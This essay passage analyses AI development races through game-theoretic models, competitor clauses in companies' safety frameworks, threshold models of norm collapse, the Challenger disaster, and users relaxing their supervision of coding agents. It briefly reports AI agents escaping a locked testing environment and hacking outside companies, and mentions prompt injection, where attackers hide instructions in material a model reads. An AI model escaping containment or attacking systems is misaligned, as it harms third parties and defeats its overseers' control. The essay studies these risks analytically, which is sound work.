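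In long races, the benefits along the way outweigh the final prize, and safe development usually prevails. Han and colleagues find that it can prevail even when the risk is low enough that less cautious development would bring higher payoffs, and they warn that regulation would do harm in those cases. However, their measure of welfare averages the developers' payoffs, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the model to developers who differ in whom they compete with.

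### Races in which companies can react

Companies repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI and can respond to each other's choices. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that set their speed at every moment. Safety, meaning the level of capability that the world can handle, rises at a constant rate. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds that level, a disaster may end both firms' profits at any time.

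They find the same three cases as in the two-company example. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which firms respond to the current state of the race. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing (keeping to the safe level) are both equilibria. If it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. On a summary measure of the hazard, the boundary between low and intermediate danger is (1 − g)(α − β), and the boundary between intermediate and high danger is (1 − g)α. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries and so favours pacing.

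In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 0.9, which falls in the intermediate range between 0.5 and 1. If its rival keeps racing, the leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down. It therefore races, for a gain of under 2%, although both firms would prefer to slow down together.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much competition speeds up AI development between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Most of the difference comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and less from each company's neglect of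 the risk it imposes on the others. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk, though this falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would choose that speed. The model therefore helps explain why companies might race that fast, but it is not evidence that they will.

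*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that they shift resources towards speed as the industry becomes more crowded. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda said in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." Similarly, in the two-company example, two fast companies both expect a net loss when D is above 117, but a company that quits while its rival stays fast still faces a 30% chance of disaster and gives up its chance of winning.

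The two models place different emphasis on what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's calibration, rivals slow down only partially, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model each company gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

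### How well the assumptions hold

In most of these models, a big enough danger makes developers careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 people, who played a repeated race in pairs for at least five rounds. Unsafe moves were faster and paid more immediately, but they added to a player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted fewer unsafe moves at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. An unplanned analysis found that players were more likely to choose unsafe work after their rival had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. The results suggest that people in a race may respond more to each other than to the danger, but strangers playing for small stakes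 are a poor stand-in for AI companies, and unplanned findings need repeating. Language models have since played the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026).

The models' results also depend on the winner gaining a large advantage. If second place in the two-company example were worth 50 instead of 0, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game for any D up to 460, and above that caution would always be the better choice. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists reasons to expect an advantage from moving first: users' data improves the product, a better model speeds up work on the next one, and customers find it hard to switch. None of these guarantees one company the whole market. The paper also describes the opposite of a race, in which each firm holds back to learn, at its rival's expense, whether the technology is safe.

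*The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an opinion essay, argues that there is no windfall for the first company to build artificial general intelligence. But companies act on the profits they expect. According to the essay, SpaceX, which now includes xAI, estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion in its stock-market filing, with about 80% of that in business applications. A market that large could make companies hurry even if several expected to share it, though they would then have less reason to cut corners to be first.

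Companies can see some of each other's choices, such as published frameworks and released models, but not training itself. In remarks reported by Quartz, Anthropic said in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Fudenberg and Koh show that if a firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, the rival can build up a lead before anyone responds. When danger is intermediate, pacing may then survive only if the delay in finding out is short enough. Information is harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model because teams choose only once, so a team can use news of a rival's capability only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that keep choosing can use what they see to respond when a rival breaks a promise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself encourages secrecy, which would make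 pacing harder to restore once companies had abandoned it.

Customers might reward caution. Han and colleagues model this by giving unsafe developers a chance of being exposed and losing their benefit for that step of the race. In a long race, a high enough chance of exposure keeps unsafe work rare. In a short race it matters much less, because the final prize is much larger than what a developer earns on the way. The model assumes, rather than shows, that customers penalize exposed developers. Customers have good reason to avoid a product that leaks their data, but less reason to pay extra for a lower risk of a catastrophe that would harm them whichever product they bought.

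The most important assumption is that safe work is slower. Han and colleagues build this into their model, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that developers "prepared to throw safety out the window" may get to superintelligence first. Neither measures how much slower safe work is. Some precautions do take time, as Anthropic's training delay in late 2026 shows. But carelessness can also cause delays. OpenAI had to pause its own training after its AI agents escaped a locked testing environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Altman's account in Axios.

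If such setbacks are common, working fast may bring only a small lead. In the two-company example, suppose a lone fast company wins 60% of the time instead of 90%. Careful work is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even if D is 0, because the fast company too often ruins its own victory. A deliberate slowdown may also cause less delay than it seems to. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power devoted to making models more capable delays the end of the period by only about four months, from 18 months to 22.1, because the total supply keeps growing. Four months could still decide a race in which the leaders are a few months apart, however.

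Companies have their own reasons to take precautions that prevent breakdowns or make a product more reliable, so they don't need an agreement to do so. They have less reason to pause a model that would sell well in order to protect the public, because the company that pauses bears most of the cost and gets only a small part of the benefit.

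## Commitments that depend on what others do

One company might keep a costly safety norm until every rival had dropped it, while another might drop it as soon as a single rival did. A model of two identical companies can't show what happens when companies this different share an industry. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) presents a model for this kind of case, in which people differ and each can see what others have done before choosing.

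### Ten developers and one changed number

Granovetter's main example was a riot. Joining becomes safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to catch any one person, but people differ in how much safety they want. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

The same reasoning applies to abandoning a norm. A developer that weakens its safety policy before any others do faces the bad press alone, but if it keeps a strict policy after all the others have weakened theirs, it may lose the most business. A developer's compliance threshold is the number of others that must abandon the norm before that developer does.

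Suppose ten developers have compliance thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The developer with threshold 0 abandons the norm whatever the others do. That is enough for the developer with threshold 1 to abandon it, those two are enough for the developer with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have abandoned it. If the developer with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first developer would still abandon the norm, but the other nine would keep it because none of them would follow a single defector.

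| Compliance thresholds | Average | Developers who abandon the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 1 for all ten | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 for one, 1 for the other nine | 0.9 | 10 |

The averages in the top two rows barely differ. The third row adapts an example from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020). Its ten developers care much less about the norm than those in the top row, since each would drop it after a single defection, but the norm survives because none of them defects first.

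For any set of thresholds, we can find the outcome by comparing the number of developers who have abandoned the norm so far with the number whose threshold is no higher than that. More developers will leave if the second number is larger, and the process stops once the two are equal. In the second row, it stops after one defection because only one developer has a threshold of 1 or less.

Granovetter imagined how newspapers would report on his two crowds of 100 people, which differed in one person's threshold. One report would describe a crowd of radicals, and the other a lone troublemaker surrounded by solid citizens. Likewise, an industry would look reckless if all ten of its developers dropped a norm, and responsible if only one did.

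He found similar jumps when thresholds followed a bell curve. With 100 people and an average threshold of 25, only about six riot as long as most thresholds are close to the average. Once the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, because a wider spread gives more people low thresholds, and when they riot, they push the count past the thresholds of the others.

Chance can also decide the outcome. Suppose an industry has ten developers, drawn at random from a large pool in which every threshold from 0 to 9 is equally common. There is a 35% chance that nobody abandons the norm, because none of the ten has threshold 0. There is a 13% chance that exactly one developer abandons it, a 28% chance that between two and eight do, and a 24% chance that all ten do. Two countries whose developers come from the same pool could therefore end up with opposite results.

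### Thresholds in writing

Thresholds are usually private, so a modeller has to assume them, but AI companies have written some of theirs down in competitor clauses. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their risks with those of competitors' models. The three companies with the longest records changed their texts as follows.

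| Company and date | What the framework provided about competitors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
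| Anthropic, February 2026 | It would adopt the strongest safeguards only if it had a clear lead or its competitors adopted them too |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Nothing |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirmed that another developer had a highly capable system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it followed its own protocols might depend on other developers adopting similar ones |
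| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The February sentence was gone, but competitors' weaker safeguards could still count in favour of accepting a risk |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | The same comparisons remained and also applied to a new set of lower thresholds |

Anthropic's clause of October 2024 and OpenAI's of April 2025 both set a compliance threshold of 1, meaning that a single careless rival is enough to permit the company to lower its safeguards. Neither clause requires the company to do so. The rival's model must also be dangerous enough to call for the safeguards. A developer with no safety policy and a weak model therefore doesn't count, but it may start to count when its models improve, even if its conduct stays the same.

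Google's February 2025 sentence included no number. Alongside it, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a collective-action problem, because one developer's protections against theft are worth much less to society if other developers don't adopt them. A hacker can steal a dangerous model from whichever company has the weakest security.

Removing the sentence in September 2025 made Google's commitment look firmer, but *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) kept more specific comparisons with other developers. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security at least matches what others apply to similar models. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has both provisions. It lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration for the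 risk that people will misuse a released model, but not for the risk from a model's ability to automate AI research. This distinction makes sense because a criminal whom one company turns away can try another company's model, whereas a second model that escapes human control is an additional danger.

Meta's February 2025 framework goes further by building the comparison with rivals' models into the capability threshold. A Meta model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". If a rival's model could do the same damage, Meta's might never reach the level at which the strictest safeguards apply.

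### The least careful company

Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little once a rival offers the same dangerous ability without them. Williams and colleagues see some sense in this, but warn that such clauses let the least responsible company set the baseline for the industry. If one company defected, others could quickly lower their safeguards to stay competitive. They also describe a slower decline, in which small increases in risk add up.

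The rapid drop corresponds to the last two rows of the first table. If every company has a threshold of 1, the norm looks secure until one company abandons it, and then everyone else can follow at once. A long period without defections is therefore poor evidence that such a norm is strong.

Before using its clause, a company would have to show that its rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure may overrate its own safeguards.

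For misuse, the claim about total risk holds only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. The argument is even weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, because lower safeguards at a second company expose its users too. Williams and colleagues compare this to an airline asking a regulator for permission to cut its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

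OpenAI's clause, which drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), contains several protections. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and "still keep safeguards at a level more protective" than the other developer's. It must also share information to support that last claim.

The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than a rival's limits how far OpenAI can lower its own. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 10 when a rival releases a similar model at 4. OpenAI could drop to just above 4, and if the rival stayed at 4, the decline would end there. The rival would still have determined roughly where OpenAI ended up. The clause doesn't specify how much stronger OpenAI's safeguards must be.

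The protection can fail if companies underestimate each other. Suppose two companies both start with safeguards at level 10, and each promises to stay 10% above the other but can see only 80% of the other's safeguards. One company sees 8 and lowers its own to 8.8. The other sees 80% of 8.8, which is about 7, and goes down to 7.7. After ten moves, the company that moved last is at 2.8, although each believes it has always been the more careful one. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation would prevent this if it were strict enough, but the frameworks don't specify how companies would check each other's safeguards.

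A company also has reasons not to use its clause. Williams and colleagues suggest that lowering a safeguard could make the company easier to sue, because it acknowledged the danger when it adopted the safeguard. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. Such obstacles can make a company's real threshold for using the clause higher than its written one.

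### Promises to follow rivals up

Commitments that depend on what others do can also raise standards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can adopt them at similar cost. GovAI's reviewers thought this would support a race to the top and encouraged other companies to make the same promise.

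This promise has an upward threshold of 1, since one better rival is enough to trigger it. If every developer made it, a single improvement could spread through the industry, but if only Anthropic does, the improvement spreads only to Anthropic. The conditions about evidence and cost also limit what can spread. A cheap filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could spread if its inventor publishes enough to show that it works, but a long pause could not, because its cost is the reason companies avoid it.

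*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Anthropic acted like the developer with threshold 0 in the model, but toward more caution. The pause will spread only if another developer is willing to join when just one company has paused.

Anthropic's promise about its most demanding safeguards applies only if it has a clear lead or all of its most advanced competitors are careful too. The requirement about competitors is almost the same as the condition in the old clause, though it sounds like a reversal. Under the old clause, Anthropic kept strong safeguards unless a rival had weak ones, which is close to keeping them only if every rival is careful.

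GovAI's reviewers note that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if other developers were lax, whereas it now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if others raise theirs. The starting point is the main difference between the two approaches, and in an assurance game it can be enough to decide whether everyone ends up careful or careless.

The starting point also matters when a company doesn't know what its rivals are doing. If Anthropic was unsure, it would by default have kept the stronger safeguards under the old policy, but it has no firm obligation to adopt them under the new one. Such uncertainty could be common, since Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies". It says it will then use its best judgement.

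### Who watches whom

So far every defection has counted equally, but a company may care more about its closest competitor than about a start-up on another continent. Granovetter describes a person who will riot once half the crowd has joined. In a crowd of 100, 48 people are rioting, so this person would stay out if everyone counted equally. But the person has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and gives friends twice the weight of strangers. The rioters then count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins.

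Unequal influence could restart the process that stopped after one defection. Suppose one of the two developers with threshold 2 regards the first defector as its main rival and counts it twice. That developer abandons the norm, the other developer with threshold 2 then sees two defectors and follows, and eventually all ten have abandoned it. But in the original industry, the norm would survive at nine companies if the developer with threshold 1 ignored the first defector.

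Granovetter's simulations of crowds with friendships suggest that the second effect is more common. Friendships usually reduced full cascades from 100 rioters to one. In the crowd with the changed threshold, friendships seldom produced more than five to ten rioters.

Cimpeanu and colleagues (2022) studied unequal influence among AI developers in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. They applied Han and colleagues' race model, in which developers copy those who do well, to networks where a few developers have many connections and most have few. The conflict between what benefits individual developers and what is best for all of them was much smaller than when everyone interacted with everyone else. They concluded that a regulator could shift the whole population by influencing a small, well-connected minority.

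That result assumes that developers copy success, but the competitor clauses let them copy a competitor's carelessness whether or not it has succeeded. Many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, so a prominent company that helped a norm spread could also do the most damage by abandoning it. GovAI's reviewers worried about this when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

### Decay and tipping in the laboratory

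Companies rarely reveal what they would have done if their rivals had behaved differently, but experimenters can ask people exactly that. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Goods Experiments*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) put 140 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. Each token was worth 1 to a person who kept it, but paid 0.4 to every member of the group if it went into a common pot. Contributing a token therefore raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own.

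Participants first stated how much they would give for each average contribution by the others. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who gave more if others did, and 23% gave nothing whatever others gave. Most of the rest gave more as others did up to a point and then less. All participants then played ten rounds with changing partners and reported what they expected others to give. Contributions fell over the rounds.

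Fischbacher and Gächter found a more general cause of the decline than the 23% who were free riders. On average, even people willing to cooperate gave somewhat less than they expected others to give. If everyone gives three-quarters of what others gave in the previous round, an average contribution of 10 tokens falls below 1 by the tenth round, even with no complete free riders. The two companies that underestimated each other's safeguards weakened their own in the same way. A promise to do roughly what rivals do will not hold a standard steady if companies usually do slightly less.

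*Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people had no strategic reason to follow their peers, because nobody's payment depended on anyone else's choice. Participants could repeatedly give money to a charity or take money from it, and they saw what some of their peers had done. Participants who knew nothing about how similar their peers were to them copied violations but ignored good behaviour, and compliance quickly eroded. When participants knew they had something in common with their peers, they copied good behaviour as well as violations, and the erosion stopped.

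If companies behave the same way, publishing examples of good conduct may have little effect unless the companies see one another as peers. The experiment also suggests that norms can erode without competitive pressure, so when a company weakens its policy after a rival has done so, it may not be responding to a commercial threat.

Two other experiments tested whether groups switch suddenly from one norm to another. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) had 194 people in ten online groups play a game in which pairs earned money if they agreed on a name for a person in a photograph. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people instructed to push a different one. These minorities overturned the convention when they made up at least about 25% of the group, and failed when they were smaller.

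*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) describes experiments in which a norm became gradually worse for the people following it, while anyone who departed from what others did was penalised. In 96% of cases, a threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept a harmful norm, even when they could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Helping participants reach a common understanding of the benefits of change enabled most groups to abandon it. This is encouraging for AI developers who all want to stop racing but are each waiting for the others, although a company that stopped alone would lose more than a participant in a laboratory.

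### From crowds to a handful of companies

The 25% figure doesn't transfer to AI companies. In a group of four, a quarter is one company, so the rule would imply that any determined company could overturn any norm. The naming game was also pure coordination, in which everyone was happy with any name as long as others used it, but keeping a pause pledge costs a company money even if everyone else keeps it. Centola and colleagues expect the critical size to vary with the setting.

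Macy and Evtushenko changed Granovetter's model so that people occasionally act before their threshold is reached or fail to act after it is. In groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical spread of thresholds, these mistakes made the outcome more predictable. Whenever participation stalled, somebody eventually acted early and got it going again. All of the groups reached nearly full participation within about 25 rounds, compared with about a quarter of groups without mistakes.

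In groups of ten, mistakes made the outcome only slightly more predictable. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation of the final share between groups was 21 percentage points with mistakes and 27 without. Small groups have larger gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might bridge them by mistake. The frontier AI industry is also a small group, so a forecast based on its average attitude to safety would be unreliable even if the average were accurate.

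Companies also have options that experimental subjects lack. Most participants in these experiments decide quickly, anonymously and for small sums. A company may take months to revise a policy, and it can talk to its rivals, sign a contract or ask a government to bind them all. These options could stop a decline that anonymous students cannot stop. But students in a contribution experiment learn exactly what their group gave, while AI companies have to guess much of what their rivals do.

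The small number of companies makes it easier to preserve a norm, because a regulator could ask each of five developers what it would do if a particular rival lowered its safeguards. This would be impossible with a large crowd. The answers might not be honest, but they would show where one company's defection could lead the rest to defect, which can't be seen in an industry-wide average.

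## How standards loosen through small exceptions

A safety standard can also slip in an organisation that has no rivals and never decides to lower it. Somebody makes a small exception, nothing bad happens, and people base the next decision on the exception instead of the original rule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged edition 2016), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She studied the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which disintegrated 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

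### The shuttle's seals

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, with rubber O-rings in the joints to hold back hot gas. NASA had designed the rings to take no damage, but on several flights the gas charred or eroded them. Engineers could see the damage only after a flight, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. They would then try a fix, such as heat-resistant putty, and fly again. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. In January 1985, on the coldest launch up to then, gas got past the main ring in one joint, and only the backup ring stopped it.

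Officials found even that flight reassuring. The physicist Richard Feynman reconstructs their reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report of the commission that investigated the accident. The erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in a test, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack at all.

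Vaughan found from the records that people had followed NASA's procedures, though she had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules. Her chapter on the accident, *System Effects*, explains how the warnings came to seem less serious. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less, which made a fix look successful. Some of the worst damage occurred in conditions so unusual that engineers didn't expect them to recur. Other damage became so frequent that it seemed to show the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA did stop flights for problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

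By the eve of the *Challenger* launch, the burden of proof had shifted. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, the temperature of the January 1985 flight. NASA's booster manager objected that the agency had never set a temperature limit for the joints and that Thiokol was trying to create one the night before a launch. Thiokol's managers then voted without their engineers and withdrew the recommendation, and the shuttle launched at an air temperature of 36°F.

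The accident had other causes besides the exceptions. Vaughan gives equal weight to NASA's need to stay on schedule to secure funding from Congress, and to a review system whose senior members depended on the project engineers for information. Feynman judged the managers more harshly. He thought they exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". They put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

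Vaughan's explanation gained support in 2003, when NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after years of accepting that foam debris struck the vehicle during launch. The same sequence had recurred 17 years after *Challenger*, although the managers responsible for the earlier decision had transferred or retired. Still, both cases come from one agency, and an investigator who starts from a disaster misses the many exceptions that turn out to be harmless or even sensible.

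### Learning the wrong lesson from luck

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people generally draw such comfort from luck. They asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which chance helped prevent a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one.

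In further experiments, people told about past near misses chose riskier options than people who were not. In one of these, the comparison group read the same page without a paragraph about near misses, according to Dillon and Tinsley's supplement. The people who read about near misses felt safer but did not necessarily think failure was less likely. A manager could therefore know the correct risk figure and still act as if the danger had fallen.

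Lucky outcomes can encourage people to take risks even when they obviously carry no information about what will happen next. In four of the five experiments in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, people who had happened to predict coin tosses correctly were willing to take bigger risks on the next tosses. People also expect employers to reward luck. On average, respondents in *Bold or reckless?* gave a worker whose gamble had succeeded a 79% chance of being promoted over a cautious colleague.

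The effect depends on how people interpret a near miss. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) reports that people make riskier choices when they see near misses as disasters that did not occur. An engineer could just as well describe an eroded O-ring as a disaster that almost happened. An article in Crisis Response Journal does not settle which interpretation would prevail in a group whose members had experienced both kinds of near miss.

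An organisation can also stop noticing its near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) summarises Peter Madsen's study of two decades of unmanned NASA flights. NASA was more likely to report near misses in periods when it emphasised safety over other goals. Reports of near misses may therefore fall even when just as many are happening.

### What a quiet period can show

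If each use of a system carries a 1% risk of disaster, ten uses will pass without a disaster about 90% of the time. Even if the risk were 5%, ten uses would pass safely about 60% of the time. It takes about 300 uses without a disaster to rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger* was lost. There was a 79% chance of such a record if the engineers were right that the risk of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, compared with near certainty under the managers' figure. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should therefore have become only 56% confident in the managers' figure. The damage to the seals was much better evidence of the risk. An internal NASA document listed 12 cases of erosion in flight, each a sign that the joints were not working as designed.

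A clean record can also hide a rising risk. Suppose a company tests each new model for 20 days, which leaves a 1% chance of a serious accident. After every release that goes well, it cuts the testing time by a tenth, and the risk rises in proportion, so half the testing would mean twice the risk. After ten releases without an accident, the company tests for seven days and the risk has nearly tripled to 2.9%. The chance of completing all ten without a serious accident was still 84%. At each step, a manager could truthfully say that the cut was small and that the previous one had done no harm.

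Anthropic extended a testing deadline that it had just missed. This resembles one step in the process, but one extension isn't enough to show that standards are gradually loosening. To detect that, an organisation has to compare its current practice with the original standard and check whether its reasons for each change still hold. After losing the shuttle *Columbia*, NASA set up an engineering centre to re-examine recurring faults that its engineers had already declared harmless.

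### Ten small risks

Small risks also add up across companies. If ten developers each add an independent 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6%, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small and none chose the total.

People disagree about whether to judge a company only by the risk it adds to what others are already doing, often called its marginal risk. The competitor clauses also rely on this comparison. Its supporters argue that withholding a model protects few people if criminals can use a rival's, and that it deprives honest users of the benefits.

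One objection is that marginal risk barely differs between careful and reckless companies. If one of the ten developers in the example stopped, the total risk would fall by 0.9 percentage points. If each developer instead had a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, 30 times the chance in the example, the total risk would be about 97%. One developer stopping would then lower it by only 1.2 points, because the other nine would probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

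Comparing each new model with the most dangerous one already available also allows danger to increase gradually. Suppose ten companies take turns releasing a model 1% more dangerous than the most dangerous one available. Each release adds very little to the existing danger. But if each company releases one model a month, the most dangerous model at the end of a year is 3.3 times as dangerous as the one at the start.

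These calculations assume that the developers' risks are independent, but developers use similar methods, so their models may well turn out safe or dangerous together. If ten developers with a 1% risk each were certain to share the same outcome, their total risk would be only 1%, and it would stay at 1% unless all ten stopped.

Marginal risk is a reasonable guide for a company that has to decide alone and can't influence the others. It is a poor standard for a regulator to apply to everyone, since every company could meet it while the total risk remained unacceptable. Much of the dispute is about whether companies can influence one another. A developer that assumes its rivals will carry on regardless will conclude that its own restraint achieves almost nothing, but if its release encourages them to lower their standards, the added risk is larger than it calculated.

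### Users who stop checking

People who use AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code, also decide how closely to supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws mainly on data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions.

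This could be normalization of deviance on a very large scale, with each uneventful session making the next check seem less necessary. Anthropic offers a more benign explanation, that people may be learning where they can trust the agent and switching from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. Experienced users interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. Many coding mistakes are easy to undo, so this can be a sensible use of attention.

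The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Anthropic lists five common reasons, and none is specifically about danger. The users with 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

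Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so even a careful user would approve most of them. But in a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

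People who had learned which commands to trust would have approved the routine ones and still stopped the dangerous one. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for an automated check to replace most approval requests. And users still reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they may be saving their attention for decisions that seem to matter more.

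Companies that build products around AI models may become complacent in a similar way. Johann Rehberger makes this argument in an essay quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). Language models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has hidden other instructions in the material they read. Companies still let the models' output trigger consequential actions. This usually goes well, so over time companies relax their precautions or drop human oversight. Rehberger thinks they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

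The essay applies Vaughan's idea by analogy and doesn't measure how often companies behave this way. Still, there is reason to trust a period without incidents even less in security than in engineering, because attackers deliberately look for weaknesses, unlike the cold weather that can make a seal fail. Attackers also have more reason to look as more valuable systems come to depend on the same technology, so a flaw that nobody exploited last year may be worth exploiting this year.

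### When a finding would stop the work

An organisation can also keep its rule and change what counts as breaking it. Feynman found an example in the shuttle's main engines. NASA's initial rule was that an engine part could fly for only half as long as two samples had run without failure. American aviation regulators count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When NASA found cracks in its blades, it set the limit at the earliest time it had seen a crack, with no margin. It then argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

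Tests of AI models leave room for interpretation. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping someone build a weapon was low. According to Holden Karnofsky, nine months and a large trial later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence doesn't establish whether the risk is low or high, reasonable people can disagree about whether a model has a dangerous capability.

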